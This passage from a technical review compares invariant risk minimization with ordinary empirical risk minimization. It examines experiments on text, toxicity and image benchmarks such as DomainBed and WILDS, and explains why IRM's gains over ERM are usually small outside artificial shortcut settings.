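| Added token, always wrong | 79.2% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 0.7 |
| Misleading wording in the second sentence | 62.6% ± 1.2 | 65.1% ± 2.3 |
| Misleading word overlap (F1 score) | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

A model trained without the added tokens scored 88.9% on the data where the token was always wrong, so IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM had lost. For the natural biases, the gains of 1.5 to 2.5 points are about as large as the variation between random seeds. On two outside test sets built to expose such biases, IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

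Dranker and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the strength of the real signal. A model could reach about 90% accuracy from the sentences alone, while the token was right only 80% of the time, so ERM gained little by relying on the token. IRM also failed to discard it completely. The study differs from the 2026 experiments in both its trainable network and its weaker shortcut, so it can't show which difference matters more.

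IRM did best when the bias was strong and affected many examples, and the training set was large. With less data, ERM did better on both natural biases. Some IRM runs collapsed, ending with accuracy near chance even on the training data. A developer could detect such runs without test data, but Dranker and colleagues found no reliable way to prevent them.

### A stable feature that does not cause the label

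IRM may find a stable feature that a person would not choose. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on news sites. They selected the training data so that comments about a particular group, such as Muslims, were toxic 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, 10% of these comments were toxic. Like Grunenwald and colleagues, they trained a linear classifier on fixed text features.

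| Group mentioned | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% ± 1.3 | 58.1% ± 2.7 |
| Muslim | 48.6% ± 0.8 | 57.0% ± 2.3 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% ± 1.0 | 60.5% ± 3.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% ± 1.0 | 62.5% ± 2.2 |

IRM gained about 5 to 10 points for three of the four groups. Its error rates were also more equal between comments that mentioned a group and those that didn't. But the researchers had tuned both methods with test data, and they estimated that a classifier that didn't use the shortcut could have reached 80%. When they added an explicit marker for the group to the input, ERM's accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points and IRM's by 2 to 6, so IRM still depended on the group, though less than ERM did.

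To find out what IRM used instead, Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by combining the vectors for its words. Adding the vectors preserves information about the comment's length, because longer comments tend to have larger sums, while averaging removes most of it. IRM scored 62.3% at test with sums, but with averages it scored 50.0% on both the familiar data and the test data, no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that comment length was the main stable feature.

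Length does not make a comment toxic, and the relation could easily fail to hold on a site with a character limit. The environments all came from the same kind of news site, so they contained no evidence that IRM could use to reject length. The experiment is only suggestive, however, because averaging also makes the features much smaller, and small features are harder to use with a classifier that penalizes large weights. A score of exactly 50.0% might also reflect a collapsed run of the kind that Dranker and colleagues saw.

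### Why label noise hurts ERM

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain why flipped labels can push ERM towards a shortcut. They compare two linear classifiers that fit all n training labels, one using the stable feature and the other the shortcut. Each memorizes the examples that its feature gets wrong. Let γ be the share of examples where the shortcut agrees with the true label, and η the share of flipped labels. The stable feature always agrees with the true label, so its classifier memorizes only the flipped labels, ηn in all. The shortcut classifier memorizes

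(1 − γ)(1 − η)n + γηn

The first term counts correctly labeled exceptions to the shortcut, and the second counts flipped labels among the other examples. Subtracting ηn leaves (1 − γ)(1 − 2η)n, the number of extra examples a model must memorize if it uses the shortcut. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.85, this is 150 examples when all labels are correct and 75 when a quarter are flipped.

Shortcuts are often easy to use and so need smaller weights, which gradient descent favors, but each memorized example adds to the total. Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut classifier has the smaller total, with high probability, if

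‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

Here w_inv and w_spu are the weights on the stable feature and the shortcut, and C is the average cost of memorizing an example. Label noise and a stronger shortcut both make this condition easier to meet. More data makes it harder, so collecting data can help ERM even when the new examples contain the same errors. The theorem assumes a linear classifier with far more input dimensions than examples and a stable feature that separates the classes perfectly before the noise is added.

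The IRMv1 penalty can discourage memorization. For a single example with label 1, the ordinary gradient raises the predicted probability. At λ = 100 and a probability of 62%, the penalty reverses the gradient and makes it about 25 times as strong. This calculation treats one example as an environment. The actual penalty averages over many examples, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Still, on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, IRM and V-REx memorized few of the flipped labels even after long training, unlike ERM and group DRO. ERM was competitive when there was almost no noise.

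This resistance to noise did not carry over to real images. On a version of Waterbirds with two training environments and 10% label noise, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% for ERM and 63.3% for IRM. On PACS with 25% noise, average accuracy was 74.5% for ERM and 71.0% for IRM. Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need less training, which leaves less time to memorize noisy labels. The shortcut may not be the easier feature, since gender in a portrait could be harder to detect than hair color. The shortcut's strength also differed by less than 2 points between environments, compared with 10 points in Colored MNIST.

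### When ERM finds the stable rule

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, prove that ERM's solution is itself an invariant predictor under certain conditions. The inputs must include all the direct causes of the label, their effect on it must be linear and the same in every environment, and no hidden variable may interfere. The inputs also can't include effects of the label, as Zheng and Teng's own variant of the two-hospital problem illustrates:

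Y = θZ₁ + ε₁

Z₂ = Y + ε₂

If ε₁ has variance b and ε₂ has variance c, ERM gives Z₁ a weight of θc/(b + c) and Z₂ a weight of b/(b + c). The weight on Z₂ approaches zero only when Z₂ is very noisy.

Zheng and Teng argue that large differences between training environments also bring ERM closer to the invariant rule. They set b to 1 and compared three environments, where c was 1, 2 and 3, with thirty environments, where c ran from 1 to 30. On the pooled data, ERM's weight on Z₂ falls from 1/3 to about 0.06. But the average noise rose along with the differences. Dividing every value of c by 100 leaves their measure of the shift between environments unchanged, yet ERM's weight on Z₂ rises to 0.87. ERM gets closer to the invariant rule here because the misleading feature predicts the label poorly on average.

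The same applies to their Colored MNIST experiment. When color disagreed with the label in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other, ERM's test accuracy was 28.3%. When the rates were 10% and 50%, it was 49.5%. This change widened the gap between the environments, but it also lowered the average accuracy of predicting from color from 85% to 70%, below the 75% available from the digit. Choe and colleagues had avoided this problem by holding the average fixed. Zheng and Teng also present more general theorems, in which enough shift limits the error of any estimator. These cannot be right as stated, because they would apply even to an estimator that ignores the data.

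ERM can even do better than a rule based on the observed causes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider a label with two causes, only one of which the learner observes:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the causes and noise terms have variance 1, and C₁ is hidden. X does not cause Y, but it carries information about C₁. With no shift, the best rule using only C₂ has a mean squared error of 2, and the best rule using both C₂ and X has an error of 1.5. If the mean of C₁ then rises by 2, the errors become 6 and 2.5, because the rule that uses X can account for half of the change. If X becomes noisier instead, that rule does worse than the C₂-only rule once the added noise has a variance above 2.

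No fixed choice of features is best for both shifts. Zuo and Wang's method learns from past environments when to rely on X, using statistics of the unlabeled inputs such as variances and correlations. It outperformed fixed choices in simulations and two applications, though only slightly in the one that predicted income from census data. It fails when a harmless shift and a harmful one change the inputs in the same way.

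### Where the results agree

Several of these experiments include estimates of how accurate the shortcut and the stable features would each be on the training data. The table compares these estimates with the test results, after the shortcut reversed.

| Experiment | Shortcut alone, in training | Stable features alone, in training | ERM at test | IRM at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language inference (Dranker and colleagues) | 85% | 75% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
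| Colored MNIST (Arjovsky and colleagues) | 85% | 75% | 17.1% | 66.9% |
| Colored MNIST, same rates (Zheng and Teng) | 85% | 75% | 28.3% | 15.2% |
| Toxic comments mentioning Black people (Adragna and colleagues) | 85% | About 80% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Colored MNIST, wider gap (Zheng and Teng) | 70% | 75% | 49.5% | 57.4% |
| Language inference with added tokens (Dranker and colleagues) | 80% | About 90% | 79.2% | 83.5% |

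IRM's largest gains over ERM came where the shortcut was more accurate on the training data than the stable features, because minimizing training error then favours the shortcut. Label noise often creates this situation, which is why so many successful demonstrations of IRM include it. When the stable features were more accurate, ERM relied less on the shortcut, so IRM had less to correct. Large gains also require a shortcut that is easy to detect. In the toxicity data, the classifier had to infer from the text which group a comment mentioned, which probably kept ERM from relying completely on that shortcut.

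A strong shortcut was not enough for IRM to succeed, however. Zheng and Teng used the same color rates as Arjovsky and colleagues, but their IRM model did worse than ERM. According to the theory and most of the experiments, the environments must differ in how reliable the shortcut is, and there must be enough data to detect the difference. The penalty weight also has to suit the task, as the actor-name experiment shows. The input must also contain a useful feature that stays stable both in training and afterwards. Comment length may have been stable only in training, and when an important cause is hidden, there may be no such feature.

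## Cross-domain error on realistic benchmarks

In most of the experiments where IRM clearly beat ERM, researchers had inserted the misleading cue or selected the data to create it. Benchmark collections are a harder test, because most of their datasets consist of photographs, medical scans or online comments that nobody chose for a particular misleading cue. On these datasets, IRM and ERM usually perform about equally well. The few larger differences depend heavily on how researchers chose the settings and scored the models.

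### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, found earlier studies of domain shift hard to compare because researchers had used different networks and datasets and often had not explained how they chose their settings. For their 2020 paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built DomainBed to test nine methods under the same conditions on seven image datasets. They hid each domain of a dataset in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. Each method got 20 random combinations of settings per hidden domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

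Someone still has to pick one of the 20 models, and a developer normally has no labeled data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for making this choice:

- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training domain and picks the model that is most accurate on it.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds back one training domain at a time, tests on it, and picks the settings with the best average result. The final model then trains on all the training domains.
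- The oracle rule picks the model that is most accurate on a sample from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but it gives some idea of what better tuning could achieve.

The table gives accuracies averaged over the hidden domains. Terra Incognita contains the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
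|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 36.0% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

With training-domain validation, IRM beat ERM by 0.7 points on both VLCS and Terra Incognita but did worse on the other five datasets. Most of the gap between their average accuracies comes from DomainNet. Without DomainNet and Colored MNIST, ERM averages 75.2% and IRM 75.0%. The other seven methods did little better, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule.

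Good standard practice explains part of ERM's strength. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM models beat the best published averages listed in their paper for four datasets, including PACS, where they scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The researchers used a larger network than most earlier work, tuned it carefully, and trained it on randomly altered copies of the images. Some copies had shifted colors and others were turned gray, which discourages a network from relying on color. This gives ERM some invariance without a penalty, provided the developer knows which features should not matter.

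### How the selection rule changes the result

IRM lost its advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST, its best-known success, when DomainBed selected models by training-domain validation. Both methods averaged about 52% accuracy over three test environments, each hidden from training in turn. Two of these are easy, because the training data then include the environment with reversed colors and color is no longer a good cue. A model that used the digit in those two cases and color in the third would average (75 + 75 + 10)/3, or 53.3%. Both methods were therefore probably following color in the third case, which is the original version of the task.

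Selecting runs by their accuracy on held-out data from the two original training environments favors runs that learned color, because the color rule is more accurate than the digit rule on that data. Even if one of the 20 IRM runs learned to use the digit, a developer who selected runs this way would discard it for one that learned color.

Colored MNIST has only two training environments once the test environment is held out. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out one of those two as well, so each run trains on a single environment and IRM has no second one to compare it with. With this method, IRM scored 36.3% and ERM scored 34.2%.

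IRM clearly outperformed ERM only under the oracle rule, where it led by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST. That lead put IRM's overall average slightly above ERM's, although ERM led by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. This is a particular problem for IRM, because ordinary validation accuracy is higher for models that use the features IRM is supposed to remove. The oracle result shows that IRM can learn the digit rule with suitable settings, but a developer without data from the new domain would still need a way to identify those settings.

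### Six datasets from WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital or camera site. Chen and colleagues used six of its datasets to compare training methods. They first trained each network with ERM, then continued with either ERM or IRMv1. They chose settings using WILDS's validation data, which for most of these datasets come from additional domains, such as a fourth hospital. This gives a developer more information than DomainBed's training-domain rule but less than DomainBed's oracle rule.

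The table gives the results in percent, with the spread across ten runs for Camelyon17 and three for the others.

| Dataset and task | What differs at test time | Score | ERM | ERM, then IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumors in tissue images | Hospital | Average accuracy | 74.3 ± 6.0 | 75.7 ± 7.4 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Emphasis on the hardest group | Accuracy on the worst group | 55.5 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 1.0 |
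| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 33.6 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 1.1 |
| iWildCam: animal species | Camera sites | Macro F1 | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 |
| Amazon: star ratings of reviews | Reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 51.1 ± 0.6 | 52.0 ± 0.0 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatments of cells | Experimental batches | Average accuracy | 30.2 ± 0.1 | 30.1 ± 0.1 |

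Macro F1 combines missed and false identifications for each species, then averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

Five of the six differences are small. On Camelyon17, the 1.4-point gain is far smaller than the variation between runs. The Amazon gain looks more reliable because IRMv1's score was the same in every run, but that score can only change in steps. The test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 reviewers, or 75 each, so one correct review changes a reviewer's accuracy by 1.33 points. ERM's average of 51.1% is what three runs would give if one scored 52.0%, as IRMv1 did, and the other two each fell one correct review short.

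CivilComments is the exception, with a gain of 13.3 points. A classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group, such as Muslims or women, as a sign of toxicity. As the last-layer experiments showed, this kind of error has little effect on average accuracy, but it does lower accuracy on the worst group. Because the training data contain examples of every group, a method can correct the error without relying on assumptions about new domains.

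Scoring on the worst group does not by itself produce a gain, because FMoW is also scored on its worst region and shows no gain. FMoW's test images come from later years, and comparing earlier years and regions may reveal little about what will change. The new hospital in Camelyon17 and the new camera sites in iWildCam pose the same difficulty.

The CivilComments gain is also weak evidence for invariance itself. Group DRO reached 69.5% and V-REx 69.0%, about the same as IRMv1. Chen and colleagues grouped the comments by both demographic group and toxicity, so every comment in a given environment has the same label. In an all-toxic environment the best classifier always predicts "toxic", and in a non-toxic one it never does. Unless the features determine the label completely, no single classifier can be best in both, so IRM's original condition cannot hold. The penalty probably helped by making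 errors more even across groups, which is what group DRO does directly. (When training started from FeAT's richer features, ERM alone reached 68.1%.)

Chen and colleagues also fitted a new last layer on frozen ERM features to see how much performance could improve. On Camelyon17, a linear classifier whose training data included some from the test hospital reached 95.1%, nearly 21 points above ERM. On FMoW, one fitted on the validation data reached 42.0%, about 8 points above ERM. The ERM features therefore contained useful information that IRMv1 did not use. On iWildCam and Amazon, however, the new classifiers did worse than ordinary ERM, even with access to test data. Chen and colleagues had trouble fitting classifiers on these two datasets and suggest that poorer features may be one reason.

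### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Poor training may explain some of IRM's weak results. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, noticed that nearly all IRM studies copied the original Colored MNIST setup, which computes each training step from all 50,000 images. Smaller batches make the steps noisier, which can help a network escape a poor solution.

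All seven versions of IRM tested did better with batches of about 1,000 images than at full batch size, with average accuracy rising from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training helped less, with the best averaging 67.6%. Batch size also affected the ranking. A version that penalizes the gradient with respect to a full classifier, instead of a single number, was about two points behind IRMv1 at full batch size but level with it in small batches. Some published differences between IRM methods may therefore come from the training setup.

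The standard test has a separate problem, because it uses only one environment, where color disagrees with the label in 90% of cases. A model that learned to predict the opposite of the label indicated by color would score 90% there and look robust, since a perfectly invariant digit rule scores only 75%. The same model would score 10% in an environment where color disagrees with the label in 10% of cases.

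Zhang and colleagues tested models in 19 environments, in which color disagreed with the label in 5% to 95% of cases. In the standard test environment, IRM Games did best of three methods, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. When color and label disagreed in fewer than 40% of cases, the order reversed. Averaged over all 19 environments, IRMv1 and Fishr each scored 67.1%, and IRM Games scored 65.5%.

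Another measure is the gap between a model's best and worst environments. A rule that used only color would average 50% with a gap of 90 points, and ERM came close, averaging 49.2% with a gap of 90.7. IRMv1's gap was 3.4 points at full batch size and 2.0 with small batches. These results confirm that IRMv1 depends much less on color than ERM does, and that a single test can rank similar methods wrongly.

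Neither improvement gave IRMv1 a clear advantage on more realistic images. The table gives average accuracy for networks trained with small batches, with the gap between the best and worst environments in parentheses. The first two datasets have artificial shortcuts. For CelebA, the researchers selected portraits so that hair color was a misleading cue for whether a person was smiling.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 |
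|---|---|---|
| Colored objects | 41.1% (86.4) | 64.4% (4.2) |
| Photographs paired with digits | 40.4% (85.5) | 61.5% (7.2) |
| CelebA | 72.4% (10.7) | 72.5% (10.2) |
| VLCS | 63.2% (12.4) | 62.7% (12.7) |
| PACS | 70.0% (14.3) | 68.9% (15.0) |

On CelebA, ERM's small gap suggests that it relied only moderately on hair color, so IRM had less to correct. Zhang and colleagues' method, BLOC-IRM, fits a classifier for each environment, averages them into one, and penalizes the average if it is not optimal in every environment. BLOC-IRM beat ERM on all three realistic datasets, but by one point or less.

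### Whether the benchmarks test the right thing

Defenders of invariance training can reply that these datasets do not contain the problem IRM is meant to solve. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in detail. It starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate in familiar domains are usually also more accurate in new ones.

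A harmful shortcut should raise training accuracy but lower test accuracy, as happens on Colored MNIST when a model switches from the digit rule to the color rule. If both accuracies rise together, a pattern called accuracy on the line, then whatever helps in training also helps at test time, and there is little reason to expect ERM to fail. Salaudeen and Chiou's team derived conditions under which a test reveals reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the pattern.

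Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A benchmark in which most sick patients still have tubes would not reveal the error.

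The criticism fits other researchers' observations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote in 2020 that Colored MNIST was the only one of their seven datasets where the domain changed the relation between image and label. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that FMoW's test images are several years newer than its training images but do not reverse the shortcuts in the training data.

Label noise can also determine whether accuracy on familiar and shifted data rises together. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the two accuracies rose together on Colored MNIST when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The same reversal occurred on a version of FMoW with noisy labels, unless training stopped before the networks had fitted the noise. ERM may therefore look more robust on a benchmark with clean labels than it would be on data with noisier labels.

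Even when accuracy on familiar and new domains rises together on average, it may not do so for every kind of example. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher familiar-domain accuracy did worse, and found some that made up more than half of the test set. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data.

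This kind of search is designed to find such groups, so their size alone does not prove that a shortcut is responsible. The evidence is stronger because the examples within a group were similar in meaning, which would not happen if they were selected by chance. These groups are well suited to comparing IRM with ERM, but IRM would not necessarily succeed where the most accurate models failed.

Tests that include a harmful shortcut only partly support the case for IRM. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and compared ERM with methods designed for domain shift. Those methods were significantly better only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut. IRMv1 also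 only tied with ERM on CelebA, even though the researchers had deliberately made hair color misleading.

The objection therefore does more to weaken the case against IRM than to support IRM. PACS and DomainNet cannot show whether IRM removes harmful shortcuts, because their shifts may not involve any. They are still useful to a developer who expects picture style to change, and they give little reason to add an invariance penalty for that kind of shift.

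### Recent results and large pretrained models

As of 2025, IRMv1 had still not outperformed ERM on the common image benchmarks. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports an average accuracy of 48.4% for ERM and 68.2% for IRMv1 across four datasets, but all of IRMv1's advantage came from colored digits and colored clothing. On PACS and VLCS together, ERM averaged 67.2% and IRMv1 67.0%.

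The same study proposed a penalty that also discourages the size of the violation from varying between training environments. It raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, accuracy with the penalty was 75.9%, below ERM's 76.7%, and none of the eight other IRM variants tested beat ERM there either.

Two datasets appear in three of these studies, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the setup:

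| Study | Network | PACS: ERM | PACS: IRM | VLCS: ERM | VLCS: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 68.9% | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| *Distribution Extrapolation*, 2025 | ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 58.4% |

ERM's accuracy on PACS varies by almost 16 points across the studies, but IRM is 1.0 to 1.3 points behind it in each one. On VLCS, IRM is slightly ahead in two studies and slightly behind in one. For shifts like these, the network and the training procedure affect accuracy far more than the choice between IRM and ERM.

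Large pretrained models have left even less room for improvement on PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, an ordinary pooled classifier averaged 96.1% accuracy on features from a large DINOv2 model, and the large CLIP model reached 98.6%, which leaves at most 1.4 points to gain. The study's own method, which gives the classifier information about each domain instead of hiding it, helped most with mid-sized models and made little difference with the largest ones.

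Larger networks can also make invariance training harder. When Zhang and colleagues widened the layers of their Colored MNIST network beyond the usual 390 units, nearly all the IRM methods lost accuracy. Those networks were trained from scratch, so the result may not apply to a small classifier on frozen pretrained features, the setup in which IRM succeeded in Grunenwald and colleagues' 2026 text experiments.

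The evidence on fine-tuning CLIP concerns invariance methods other than IRM. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that domain-adversarial training, which discourages features that reveal an example's domain, did worse than plain fine-tuning. A new method that separates classification from domain information did better. But on the most unfamiliar datasets, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than CLIP with no fine-tuning.

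CLIP's training data may include the benchmarks' picture styles, so its high scores do not prove that scale has solved domain shift. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* cites an experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), who retrained CLIP using only natural images. Its accuracy in unfamiliar domains fell to about the level of models trained only on ImageNet, a much smaller photo collection. A score of 98.6% on PACS is therefore a poor guide to the error a developer should expect at a hospital or camera site whose data resemble nothing in the pretraining collection.
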